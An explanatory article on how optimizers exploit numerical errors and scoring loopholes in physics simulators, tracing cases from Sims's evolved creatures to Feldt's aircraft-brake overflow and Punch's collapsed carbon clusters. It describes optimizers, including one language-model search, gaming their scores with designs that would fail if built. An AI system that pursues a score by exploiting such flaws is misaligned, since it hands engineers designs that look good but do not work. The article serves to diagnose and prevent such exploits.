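# Optimizers that exploit numerical errors in physics simulators

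## How a simulator calculates motion and how an optimizer uses it

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how a physical system behaves, such as how a robot's legs move, how a beam bends under load, or how light spreads through glass. Engineers use simulators because a calculation costs far less than building and testing the real thing. Many also connect the simulator to an optimizer, a program that searches through thousands or millions of candidate designs for the one with the highest score. The score is a number from the simulation, such as the distance a robot walked.

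Every simulator uses approximations, and some of them give simulated objects more energy, speed or strength than real objects could have. An optimizer searching for high scores tends to find designs that benefit from these errors. Such a design is called an exploit if its score depends on an error or gap in the program and it would not perform if built. Researchers have collected exploits since the 1990s, when virtual swimmers gained impossible speed by twitching. New cases were still appearing in 2026, when a language-model search produced solar panel structures that levitated.

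### What happens in one time step

A physics engine is a simulator for moving bodies. It cannot follow motion continuously, so it divides time into short intervals called time steps and repeats the same calculations in each. It adds up the forces on every body (gravity, motors, springs, drag) to find the acceleration, then uses the acceleration to update the velocity and the velocity to update the position. It also checks for bodies that touch or overlap and pushes them apart. The next step starts from the resulting state.

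Engines do these steps in different orders. In the robotics pipeline that *ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes as standard, the engine detects contacts, resolves them, and then advances the motion. The open-source engine DART updates velocities, corrects them for contacts, and then moves the bodies, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*. The errors that optimizers exploit can arise under either order.

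The simplest rule for the update is explicit Euler integration. Write x for position, v for velocity, a for acceleration and h for the length of the time step:

x(t + h) = x(t) + h · v(t)

v(t + h) = v(t) + h · a(t)

The engine calculates each step as if velocity and acceleration were constant. Both actually change during the step, and the difference between the true motion and the computed motion is the integration error.

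*An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling* (Witkin and Baraff, 1997) illustrates the error from time-stepping with a point that should move in a circle forever. Each step moves the point in a straight line that ends slightly outside its current circle. The next step starts from this larger circle, so the path spirals outward. A shorter time step slows the drift but never removes it. Halving the step cuts the error per step to about a quarter, but the engine needs twice as many steps to cover the same period, so the total error falls only by about half while the amount of computation doubles.

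When a body swings back and forth on a spring, explicit Euler multiplies its energy by 1 + h²ω² at every step, where h is the time step and ω is the body's angular frequency. With a time step of 0.001 seconds, the energy of a body that swings once per second grows by about 4 per cent in a second. If the body swings ten times per second, its energy grows about fiftyfold in the same time. This added energy has no physical source. An engineer who tests the engine on slow, ordinary motion could easily conclude that it works fine.

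Semi-implicit Euler improves the rule a lot with a small change: it computes the new velocity first, then uses it to update the position. MuJoCo, an engine used heavily in reinforcement learning research, doesn't offer the explicit version. Its documentation, *Computation*, calls the semi-implicit one "strictly better" and standard in physics simulation. But the commercial game engine CryEngine uses the explicit rule, also called forward Euler, according to its *In Depth Simulation Description*. The semi-implicit rule also isn't always accurate enough. MuJoCo ships an example of a complicated pendulum that diverges quickly under two of the engine's integrators, loses energy under another, and conserves energy well only under fourth-order Runge-Kutta, a more elaborate method that evaluates the forces four times per step.

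Large errors are in some ways less worrying than small ones, because they are easy to notice. When the time step is too long for the forces involved, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the simulation blows up. MuJoCo checks for extremely large values and resets the state when it finds them, but that kind of check doesn't catch a slow gain or loss of energy.

### Touching bodies

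Contact is harder to simulate than free motion because it happens abruptly. A ball is above the floor at one step and may be inside it at the next. *Baraff Siggraph 97 Course Notes* (Baraff, 1997) describes a remedy in which the engine goes back and narrows down the moment of impact until the overlap is smaller than a set tolerance. Most modern robotics engines skip this because predicting every collision in a complex scene takes too much computation, according to the survey *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023). These engines take fixed steps and allow some overlap. A fast enough body can even pass through a thin wall between two steps without the engine detecting a collision.

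Contact response is how the engine handles an overlap, and there are two common approaches. In one, the penalty method, the engine places an imaginary spring between the overlapping surfaces, which pushes harder as the overlap deepens. Drumwright (2008), in *A fast and stable penalty method for rigid body simulation*, notes that the usual implementation of this method makes bodies oscillate and leaves considerable overlap. The springs also have to be stiff to keep objects from sinking into each other, and stiff springs require short time steps, as *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes for this whole family of models.

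For example, a 1-kilogram ball reaches the floor at 10 metres per second in a simulator that runs 60 steps per second and models the floor as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. If the ball is just above the floor at the end of one step, it is almost 17 centimetres inside the floor at the end of the next. It is still at full speed, because the engine calculated the force for that step while the ball was above the floor, where the spring exerts none. The engine now computes a force of about 1,670 newtons and applies it for a whole step, which changes the ball's velocity by about 28 metres per second. The ball leaves the floor at almost 18 metres per second, with more than three times its original energy. At 1,000 steps per second, the ball would sink at most a centimetre before the spring began to act, and the spring would turn it around over about thirty steps.

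The other approach uses impulses. An impulse is a force multiplied by the time for which it acts, and in an engine it amounts to a sudden change of velocity. The solver, the part of the engine that does the numerical work, computes impulses that stop the bodies from moving further into each other, on the condition that a contact can push but never pull. This avoids the stiff springs but doesn't remove an overlap that already exists, so many engines add a correction in which the solver targets a larger outward velocity for a deeper overlap. Le Lidec and colleagues present this correction as a way to keep overlaps from growing over time, and it is sensible for that purpose. But it also makes a body at rest that overlaps the floor leave it with a speed that nothing physical supplied.

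Friction requires further compromises because the exact laws of frictional contact take a lot of computation to solve, and each engine relaxes them differently. Under the relaxation that MuJoCo and the engine Drake use, a contact force can act on a sliding body slightly before it touches anything. The gap at which this happens equals the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed, which is half a millimetre for a coefficient of 0.5, a speed of 1 metre per second and a step of one millisecond. MuJoCo's documentation justifies the choice on the grounds that all real materials deform and that the deviation makes soft contacts more realistic. Le Lidec and colleagues report that people still debate whether it matters for robotics, but they also find that some common approximations make simulations differ severely from reality. Half a millimetre is probably harmless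 for a walking robot, but the gap grows with speed, which the optimizer's score often rewards.

Rounding also introduces error, because a computer usually stores each number to only about 7 or about 16 digits. In the shorter format, the closest positions the engine can represent 10 kilometres from the origin are about a millimetre apart. Each rounding error is tiny, but according to MuJoCo's documentation, any numerical difference between two states, however small, becomes significant as the simulation runs, especially where bodies collide, and real collisions are similarly sensitive.

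### The search loop

An optimizer runs the simulator in a loop. It proposes a candidate, simulates it, reads the score, keeps the candidate if it scores well compared with the others, and varies the candidates it kept to make new proposals. In evolutionary algorithms, which are modeled on biological evolution, the candidates form a population, the variation comes from random changes, and the score is called fitness. Lehman, Clune and colleagues give the example of a legged robot in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field. The robot's fitness is the distance it walks before it falls, and the algorithm breeds new controllers from those that got farthest.

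Other optimizers use the same loop but produce new candidates differently. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller by trial and error to favor actions that brought more reward (the score). Gradient methods calculate how small changes to the design would affect the score, then change the design in the direction that raises the score. In other searches, a language model writes the new candidates, often with earlier ones and their scores in its prompt.

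All of these optimizers select candidates by score. Suppose one simulated robot walks 9 metres with a good gait, and another drifts 9 metres because its feet keep sinking into the floor and bouncing out. Both score 9, because the score doesn't reflect how they covered the distance. If the drifting robot reaches 10 metres, the optimizer keeps it over the walking one. A language model could in principle notice from a description of the task that something is wrong, but that wouldn't affect which robot is kept as long as selection depends only on the score.

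The optimizer can also exploit a flaw without being given any information about it, because it tries so many candidates that it is likely to find the flaw by chance. If an error affects one random candidate in ten thousand, an engineer who tries ten designs by hand has a 0.1 per cent chance of encountering it, while a search that tries a hundred thousand almost certainly will. If the error raises the score, the search will then produce variations of that candidate and keep those that use the error better. A simulator can therefore be good for checking designs that people made but unsafe to search in, and years of checking such designs without trouble are little evidence that a search would be safe.

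### Three kinds of failure

When a high-scoring design turns out to be useless, the cause may be the calculation, the physics that the program covers, or the score.

A numerical artifact is a result that comes from how the simulator calculates, not from the equations it is meant to solve. The ball that bounced off the floor at 18 metres per second is an example. The equations for a ball and a spring conserve energy, so the extra energy came from the coarse time step.

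A simulator has missing physics when it leaves out a real effect or constraint. For example, a program that omits air resistance may solve its equations accurately and still produce a racing car design with far too much drag.

An objective loophole is a way to score well under correct physics without doing what the designer wanted. The standard examples come from evolved virtual creatures. In 1994 Karl Sims published work on creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and simple neural controllers evolved together. To get them to move on land, he scored their average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for limbs or snakelike motion, but early on he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. A tower 10 metres tall that tips over moves its centre by about 5 metres, so falling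 alone gives it an average speed of about half a metre per second over the ten seconds. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that it had already used up the energy of its initial height.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping on a different simulation platform, and met the same problem twice. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This mostly worked, and produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally a run produced a tall, static tower, whose centre of gravity was high from the start. So he changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and whichever block had begun closest to it, which gave a static tower nothing. Some extremely tall creatures then scored almost ten times better than the earlier jumpers. When he watched them, he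 saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature got its score without jumping, by kicking the foot of the pole off the ground, falling head first, and swinging its foot high into the air as it turned over.

None of this requires a bug. A real pole with a heavy top would fall over the same way, and a real foot would swing up. If Krcah had cut his time step to a hundredth of its length, the engine would have computed the somersault more accurately, but the score would have stayed about the same.

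Distinguishing numerical artifacts, missing physics and loopholes in the score is useful because each needs a different repair. A better solver or a shorter time step can remove a numerical artifact. Missing physics calls for a new term in the model, and a loophole calls for a new score, which may have a loophole of its own. A simple first test is to run the winning design again with half the time step. If most of the score disappears, the design was probably exploiting numerical error. Witkin and Baraff recommend a similar comparison inside the solver, between one full step and two half steps, to estimate the error. Rerunning the design is a less reliable test when there are many collisions, because small numerical differences grow and even a design that doesn't exploit them may take a different path the second time. It then makes more sense to compare average scores over many runs than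 to compare two individual runs.

Some cases fit more than one category. Lehman and colleagues recount how Christian Gagné and co-workers evolved a lens system that beat two earlier families of solutions, both supposedly close to optimal, by a factor of two. The system met every formal specification of the problem, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a badly chosen score, which is reasonable because nobody had told the program to prefer thin lenses. It would be just as reasonable to classify it as missing physics, since the specification didn't account for the weight of the glass or the difficulty of making it. Under either classification, a more precise optical calculation would still have ranked this design first.

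## Evolved virtual creatures that moved on false energy

The physics was correct when Karl Sims's tall creatures fell over, so he only had to change how he scored them. Other creatures from the same project moved using false energy, which is energy a simulated body gains without any physical source, so he had to repair the simulator.

### How Sims bred his creatures

Sims did the work at Thinking Machines, which made parallel supercomputers. The four-minute video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows creatures from many separate runs that swam, walked, jumped, followed a light or fought over a green cube.

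Each creature's genome encoded both its body and its controller, and Sims didn't specify any limbs or gaits. The genome was a small graph. Each node specified the size of a rectangular block and the type of its joint, and each connection specified where the next block attached. A node could connect back to itself, so one gene could produce a tail of similar segments. In the controller, sensors measured joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light. Simple units added, multiplied or compared signals, or produced oscillations, and their outputs became forces at the joints. Each block carried its own piece of the controller, so a mutation that duplicated a flipper also duplicated the circuit that moved it.

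A population usually had 300 creatures. The simulator tested each one for about ten seconds of simulated time. The best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with higher scorers producing more offspring. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors. A run could include 30,000 trials, which is more than 80 hours of simulated time. Sims inspected the most successful creatures at the end of each run because watching every trial would have taken too much patience.

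For swimming, he turned gravity off and added drag, which resisted each moving surface in proportion to its area and its speed in the direction it faced. The simulated water didn't move, but a creature could still push itself forward by sweeping a flat surface backward. He scored creatures on their average speed, with extra weight on the last part of the trial so that a single push at the start wouldn't win. Most runs produced creatures that paddled or wagged a tail, and some produced long, snakelike ones that wound through the water.

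### Swimmers that twitched

Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that Sims's simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated integration errors when parts moved quickly. Some early swimmers evolved to exploit these errors by rapidly twitching small body parts, and they moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. The account gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the speed was false.

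The muscle design may explain why the creatures twitched small parts. Sims limited the force of each muscle in proportion to the maximum cross-section of the two blocks it connected. If the larger block set that limit, a tiny block attached to a big one had a muscle far too strong for the tiny block's size. A cube one tenth as wide as another has a thousandth of the mass, so the same force accelerates it a thousand times as much. When a joint bent past its limit, a spring also pushed the block back, and a light block on a spring vibrates faster than a heavy one. This is an inference from the design Sims published, and the early version with the bug may have differed.

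### Where the energy comes from

The growth factor for explicit Euler, 1 + h²ω² per step, follows from a short calculation for a block on a spring. The calculation is an illustration and does not reproduce Sims's code. It uses an undamped oscillator, a body that should swing back and forth forever with constant energy. If x is its position, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency, the spring gives it an acceleration of −ω²x. Explicit Euler with a time step h then computes

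x_new = x + h · v

v_new = v − h · ω² · x

The energy of the body, per kilogram, is

E = ½ (v² + ω²x²)

To find the energy after the step, put x_new and v_new into this formula and multiply out the squares. The velocity part contributes a cross term of −2hω²xv and the position part contributes +2hω²xv, so these cancel. What remains is the old energy plus h²ω² times the old energy:

E_new = (1 + h²ω²) · E

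The added term is a square, so it is never negative, and every step adds energy wherever the body is in its swing. The gain depends only on the product hω, which measures how far the oscillation advances in one step. The user fixes h, but ω depends on the evolved creature's body and controller.

With a time step of 0.01 seconds, 100 steps cover one second. The table compares explicit Euler with fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which evaluates the forces four times per step.

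| Angular frequency ω | Swings per second | Energy after one second, explicit Euler | Energy after one second, fourth-order Runge-Kutta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.01 times the original | unchanged to within 0.001 per cent |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 times | unchanged to within 0.001 per cent |
| 50 | 8 | about 5 billion times | 0.98 times |

In the last row, the body would swing about 70,000 times as far as it should, which anyone would notice. The error in the middle row would be harder to notice, because a creature with 2.7 times its proper energy might simply look strong.

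In water, drag removes energy while the integration error adds it. If drag should remove energy at an average rate c, meaning that a fraction c·h disappears in each short step, the energy of the oscillator changes under explicit Euler by an average factor of

1 − c · h + h²ω²

The false energy exceeds the loss to drag once hω² is greater than c. At a time step of 0.01 seconds, hω² is 1 per second for ω = 10 and 25 per second for ω = 50, so moving a part five times as fast makes the error's effect 25 times as large. A slow paddler therefore still loses energy overall and looks normal. This fits Lehman and colleagues' description of a method that worked for typical motion but failed for twitching.

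Runge-Kutta does much better, and the reason isn't just that it does more work per step. Suppose explicit Euler gets the same number of force calculations, by taking 400 steps in the second instead of 100. At ω = 50 it still multiplies the energy by about 490. Runge-Kutta samples the forces at the start, middle and end of the step and combines them so that most of the errors cancel. Its energy factor per step is

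1 − (hω)⁶/72 + (hω)⁸/576

For small hω this is slightly below 1, so the body loses a little energy. An engineer may find a 2 per cent loss as acceptable as a 2 per cent gain, but in a search the sign of the error matters as well as its size, because selection for speed favours creatures that gain energy over those that lose it. Fourth-order Runge-Kutta can also add energy. Its factor rises above 1 when hω exceeds about 2.8, which at this time step means more than 45 swings per second.

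### The integrator Sims published

The system that Sims described in 1994 used Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg instead of Euler integration. This fourth-order method makes one extra force evaluation to estimate its error, then adapts the step size. It typically took between one and five steps for each thirtieth of a second, so its steps lasted roughly 7 to 33 milliseconds. Lehman and colleagues write that Sims "first" used Euler and that later patches blocked the exploits, so he probably replaced the Euler method before he published, which would reconcile the two accounts. They don't say that the new integrator was the patch for the twitching swimmers.

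Adapting the step size is a good defence against twitching. With a fixed step, the simulation becomes less accurate as a creature moves faster. Sims's method counters this by shortening the step when faster motion raises the estimated error. But it limits only the estimated error, so a small energy gain within the tolerance can still repeat at every step.

Creatures that need short time steps also take longer to simulate. Sims didn't want processors to sit idle while the slowest trials finished, so he started new generations without waiting for them and left those creatures out of that round of reproduction. In his competition experiments, he gave the slowest few a score of zero. This may have removed some creatures that twitched rapidly, but it would also have removed those that were slow to simulate only because their bodies were complicated.

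Sims warned in his published description that any bug that lets energy leak in, or even a rounding error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He added that letting the creatures find bugs could be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily the most practical one.

### Creatures that hit themselves

A better integrator doesn't fix errors in how the simulator handles collisions. Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims evolved creatures to jump, some struck the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

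A body can't lift itself by striking itself. If the left paddle pushes on the right paddle, the right one pushes back just as hard, so the creature's total momentum stays the same. To jump, a creature has to push on the ground. A simulator conserves momentum only if its code applies exactly equal and opposite impulses to the two paddles. Suppose a clap should give each paddle an impulse of 1 newton-second, in opposite directions, but the code gives one of them 1.1. A 10-kilogram creature then gains a centimetre per second from every clap. At ten claps per second, it gains a metre per second in ten seconds.

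Corners are hard for contact code in general. The direction of the push is obvious when two flat faces meet, but two corners can have several plausible directions, and a tiny change in position can switch the engine from one to another. Neither Sims nor Lehman and colleagues identify the actual fault.

A rare fault also helps a jumper more than a swimmer. Sims scored jumpers by the maximum height their lowest part reached during the trial, and he mentions average height as an alternative. When maximum height is the score, one faulty collision in ten seconds is enough to win, whatever the creature does for the rest of the trial. A swimmer had to keep twitching, because its score counted the distance it travelled over the whole trial and gave extra weight to the end.

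Another version of the story involves locomotion. In *The Power of Simulation*, an essay about Sims's video, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles describes creatures that grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. She attributes this to a bug in how the simulated world conserved momentum. Her account agrees with an earlier mailing-list post, *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, in which Witham (1997) recalled that creatures could gain momentum by "clacking two parts together" and that Sims found the bug because organisms evolved to use it. Without that post, Hayles's essay would be weak evidence, since she wasn't involved in the experiments and cites no source for the detail.

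These reports may all describe a single bug. A fault that adds momentum when two parts collide would launch a jumper upward and drive a swimmer or crawler forward, depending on which movement the score rewarded. The general story seems well supported, though the account of the paddles is less certain. Sims co-wrote the collection that describes the jumpers, and his page for the video links to outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

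### Soft robots that shrank to get a coarser simulation

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues returned to Sims's idea with soft bodies. They noted that evolved bodies hadn't become obviously more complex in nearly two decades, and one hypothesis was that rigid parts limited them. Their robots were made of small cells of different materials, some of which swelled and shrank rhythmically, like muscle. Hod Lipson, a co-author, illustrates how a solver can simulate a soft structure as a network of beams and masses.

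Such a network contains many springs and needs short time steps, so the simulator used a rule of thumb to save computation. According to Lehman and colleagues, it treated bodies with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps than bodies with fewer cells.

Evolution then reduced the bodies to a few cells. Because the time step was long, the bottom cells moved into the floor between calculations, before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed them back out, which added false energy and made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. They presumably drifted because their bodies were lopsided, which made each small hop land a little further along.

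The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Like the ball that bounced too high, a cell just above the floor at the end of a step travels for a full step before the engine applies any force from the floor. If it moves down at speed v, its depth in the floor becomes

d = v · h

If the engine represents the floor as a spring with stiffness k, this overlap stores an energy of

½ · k · d² = ½ · k · v² · h²

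On a real springy floor, compressing the spring would have slowed the cell, because the stored energy would have come from its motion. In the simulation, the cell keeps its full speed and the spring's energy is added from nothing. This energy grows with the square of the time step, so making the step ten times as long adds a hundred times as much.

For example, a 1-gram cell moves down at 0.5 metres per second onto a floor with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Cheney's simulator. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, the cell sinks 0.05 millimetres into the floor in one step, and the overlap stores about a millionth of a joule, or 1 per cent of the cell's initial kinetic energy. With a time step of 1 millisecond, it sinks 0.5 millimetres, and the overlap stores energy equal to the cell's initial kinetic energy.

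The ratio of the free energy to the kinetic energy is kh²/m, where m is the mass of the cell. For a mass on a spring, k/m equals ω², so the ratio is (hω)², the same fraction of the energy that explicit Euler adds at every step. In both cases, the body travels too far before the simulator updates the force on it.

How much of the stored energy the cell carries away depends on the update rule and on when within a time step it reaches the floor. Some bounces may gain no energy or even lose it. A random body would have a mixture of gains and losses, but selection keeps the bodies whose rhythm happens to produce bounces that gain energy.

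The rule of thumb might have worked well for robots designed by hand, but evolution could also change the number of cells. Each design therefore set the accuracy of its own simulation, and the designs with the least accurate simulations could get the most free energy. As a result, the search selected for a coarse simulation as much as for a good body, even though the genome did not include the time step.

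The number of cells also isn't a very good guide to the time step that a collision needs. A cell that hits the floor at a given speed sinks equally far in one step whether its body has five cells or five hundred. Removing cells may make the rest of the body easier to simulate, but it doesn't change the stiffness of the floor.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Cheney's team made three changes. They increased the damping when a body touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a creature, and adjusted the time step calculation to reduce how far bodies sank into the ground. The adjusted time step addresses the cause most directly. The minimum size only rules out the bodies for which the time step calculation worked worst, and a larger body could still exploit any remaining error at its own time step. Damping removes energy from every contact, including those that added no false energy,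 so it may also slow creatures that walk properly.

A simpler safeguard would be to test every candidate with the same short time step, but this would take more computing time. A faster compromise is to search with the fast rule, then retest the highest-scoring candidates with a fixed short time step before any of them reproduce.

### Commercial engines had the same problem

Sims and Cheney's team each fixed specific faults in simulators they worked with closely. Researchers using an off-the-shelf engine may not be able to do this. Taylor and Massey's 2001 paper *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how they rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with an engine from MathEngine, the company where they both worked at the time.

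They kept most of Sims's design, including populations of about 300 and runs of 50 to 100 generations. But they replaced his blocks with rounded cylinders, which the engine could check for collisions much more efficiently, and his muscles with ones that turned a joint toward a desired angle. Their time step was usually 0.05 seconds, 1.5 to 7 times as long as the steps he reported.

Some of Taylor and Massey's creatures "exploded", with body parts flying off in random directions. The forces and velocities became too great for the engine to handle at that step size, and numerical errors built up until the solver could no longer find a consistent answer and the engine computed wrong velocities. Taylor and Massey had tried to limit the forces at the joints, but creatures still evolved that exceeded the engine's limits.

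The way the engine represented joints made this possible. Sims's solver stored the angle of each joint and calculated the positions of the blocks from those angles, so connected blocks couldn't separate. MathEngine treated every part as a separate body and computed the forces needed to hold the parts together. Taylor and Massey note that this approach can potentially handle harder cases, such as bodies with closed loops and many contacts. But when numerical error opened a gap at a joint, a correction had to pull it closed, much like the one that pushes overlapping bodies apart. If such a correction overshoots, it can add energy.

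The researchers couldn't remove the fault, so they tried to detect it. The engine issued warnings when a breakdown was near, and they stopped a creature's trial if it caused too many. They also stopped a trial if signs such as very high velocities showed that the creature had already exploded. Without these checks, an explosion could have scored well on distance. But a creature that caused a few warnings and stayed under the limit kept its score. The checks could also miss a swimmer with a modest, steady supply of false energy, because it might never cause a breakdown.

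An energy check would catch more of these errors. The simulator can add up the work done by the muscles, subtract the losses to drag and friction, and compare the result with the energy of the moving body. If the body has more energy than that, the simulation has an error, even if every velocity looks reasonable. For self-collisions, checking momentum in the same way would be more direct.

Taylor and Massey found newer software more stable, but reported that MathEngine's later product, its competitor Havok and the other engines they had used for such work all had weaknesses in some situations, and that an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably run into them. Sims had given a similar warning seven years earlier, but Taylor and Massey added that they expected to need stability checks with any engine, including those that professional developers had built for others to use.

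Taylor and Massey also had trouble with loopholes in the objective. Some swimmers gave one strong push and then coasted to a halt. Others began the trial folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass and so raised the score. The researchers tried other measures, such as the distance moved by whichever part had moved least, but creatures often still seemed able to score highly without the desired behaviour.

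The biologist Thomas Ray used the same version of the MathEngine software, but he wanted the instability. He watched the creatures and picked the ones he liked as parents. He selected some whose parts flew apart for a moment and then returned to their proper places, and rejected those that never recovered. Taylor and Massey explain that he cared more about how the creatures looked than about whether they obeyed real physics. The numerical error served his purpose, and it did no harm because nobody was going to build the creatures.

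### A robot that flew away in 2026

More than thirty years after Sims's work, researchers are still finding exploits like these. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, describes a student who was evolving soft robots. The student planned to use an island model, in which several populations evolve separately, to make the robots more reliable. The supervisor suggested first trying an ordinary genetic algorithm on a simple task.

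The student sent a graph of the best score in each generation. The score started low, rose, and then levelled off, as it does when a search works. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. In the video, the robot used a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

The post doesn't name the simulator or explain the bug, so we can't tell whether the lift came from a long time step, a bad collision or something else. It is still useful as evidence about detecting such errors, because a curve of this kind shows only that the algorithm is finding higher scores. The curve can rise and level off in the same way whether the robots are getting better at walking or at using an error. Adding more populations wouldn't necessarily have helped, since each would have evolved in the same faulty simulator.

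The supervisor spotted the problem by watching one video, because a soft robot that takes off is obviously wrong. According to the post, the same thing could happen in more complex and opaque optimization problems, where there may be no video that makes the error obvious.

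## Aircraft brakes and carbon clusters that broke the force calculation

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, had only suspiciously good scores as a sign that something was wrong, with no video of a flying robot to make it obvious.

Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they land. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and a computer controls how hard the drums are braked. Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, place the system on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt (1998), *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes one for runways. The cable, drums and brakes work the same way in both.

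In the 1998 version, the evolved program ran once for every 10 metres of cable. It received the length of cable already out and the speed of the drum, and returned the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. It didn't receive the aircraft's mass, which could be anything from 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms. The aircraft arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second and had to stop within 335 metres. The pilot could take a deceleration of at most 2.8 g (2.8 times the acceleration of gravity) and the cable a force of at most 360 kilonewtons, while the limit for the hook depended on the aircraft's mass and speed. An aircraft arriving at 100 metres per second needs an average deceleration of about 1.5 g to stop in time, so braking at twice the average, even briefly, would exceed the pilot's limit.

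The score added up penalties for broken limits, so zero was perfect. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect brakes almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt looked for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and began to suspect the simulator. The fault was in how it calculated the force when the hook catches the cable. Some programs created a force too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded this overflow as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, so a brake that would have wrecked the aircraft got a perfect score.

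In the 1998 experiment, Feldt ran the search 80 times. Each run evolved 1,000 programs over 200 generations and tested each program on 25 simulated landings. He then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. The most reliable one failed on 392, the least reliable on 3,609, and the average was about 1,300. Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, concludes that the task had been too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

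The anecdote doesn't explain how the aircraft stopped. An aircraft with no force on it doesn't slow down, so under the 1998 scoring it would have run past 335 metres and received a heavy penalty. Perhaps the zero affected the recorded stresses but not the calculation of the aircraft's motion, or perhaps the force was zero only for an instant. The 1997 score may also have given less weight to the stopping distance.

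### Zero or infinity

Lehman and colleagues explain that numbers too large to store roll over to zero, as integers do on most computers. A 32-bit integer has 4,294,967,296 possible values, and a calculation that runs past the last one continues from the first. For example, multiplying 65,536 by 65,536 gives exactly 4,294,967,296, which the computer stores as 0. Most overflows would give some other number. If the format allows negative numbers, about half of the possible results are negative, and a check for forces above 360 kilonewtons would also let all of those through.

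Physics software usually uses floating-point numbers. Under the standard rules, a result above about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in the 32-bit format, or 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ in the 64-bit format, becomes infinity instead of wrapping around. An infinite force exceeds every limit, so it should have earned the worst possible score. Feldt mentions that the evolved programs could use floating-point numbers, but doesn't specify how the simulator stored forces.

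The simulator may have used integers somewhere in the force calculation, but floating-point arithmetic could also have turned the infinity into something harmless at a later step. Dividing an ordinary number by infinity gives zero. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives a value called "not a number", and any test of whether this value exceeds a limit is false. A score that penalizes only forces above the limit would then apply no penalty.

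Evolved programs can easily produce enormous numbers. Feldt's 1998 programs could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and in half of the settings they could also use exponentials. Squaring 100 five times gives 10⁶⁴. A real brake has a maximum pressure, and capping every command at that maximum would probably have prevented the overflow.

Testing the simulator on ordinary landings wouldn't have revealed the fault. The most energetic landing in Feldt's requirements, at 88 million joules, takes an average force of about 263,000 newtons to stop within 335 metres. If the simulator stored forces in newtons as signed 32-bit integers, they would overflow at about 2.1 billion newtons, roughly 8,000 times as much. A person writing a brake controller would have no reason to apply a force anywhere near that large.

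This kind of error was especially dangerous because Feldt was evolving the software to get many different programs for the same job. Three could then vote, and the majority could overrule one that made a mistake. In the best case he found, voting reduced failures from 559 to 444 in 10,000 landings. But programs that evolve in the same simulator can all learn the same exploit, in which case voting doesn't correct the error. Feldt warns that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is a "single point of failure".

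### Searching for faults on purpose

Optimizers can also be used to look for software faults deliberately. According to Lehman and colleagues, the braking episode led to theories about using evolution to test software and to refine knowledge of its requirements. Researchers in search-based software engineering, which applies optimizers to programming problems, later recognized this as important early work. But others had already been using search to generate test data since the 1970s, and Feldt's thesis discusses a 1996 system by Jones and colleagues that evolved inputs to exercise every branch of a program.

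Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, doesn't mention the overflow, but used 400 evolved brake programs to study the requirements themselves. Some programs were gentler on the pilot but worse at stopping in time, and others did the reverse, which suggested a basic trade-off. None of the 400 broke the limit on the cable, so Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. The overflow makes this result worth checking, because a simulator that recorded enormous forces as zero would also produce it. The cable probably was strong enough, though. If its two sides share the load, even the most energetic landing puts an average of only about 130 kilonewtons on each.

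The thesis also describes more direct methods. Tracey and colleagues wrote down conditions that a program's output should meet, then searched for valid inputs that came ever closer to violating them. The score in this search deliberately rewards what the early brake programs did by accident. Feldt built a workbench that evolves tests and shows the programmer surprising ones. In a small trial with a developer's routine for finding the largest element in a list, the search produced lists that mixed numbers with text. The routine couldn't compare the two, and the developer realized that the specification had to rule out such lists.

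### Carbon atoms at a single point

William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who wanted to find new forms of carbon similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. Stable structures have low energy, so Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. The physicists supplied a model of the forces between carbon atoms. Lehman and colleagues, including Punch, call this model well-vetted.

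The search found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists were irritated and asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics. Punch's team asked in return why the physics model hadn't handled this case.

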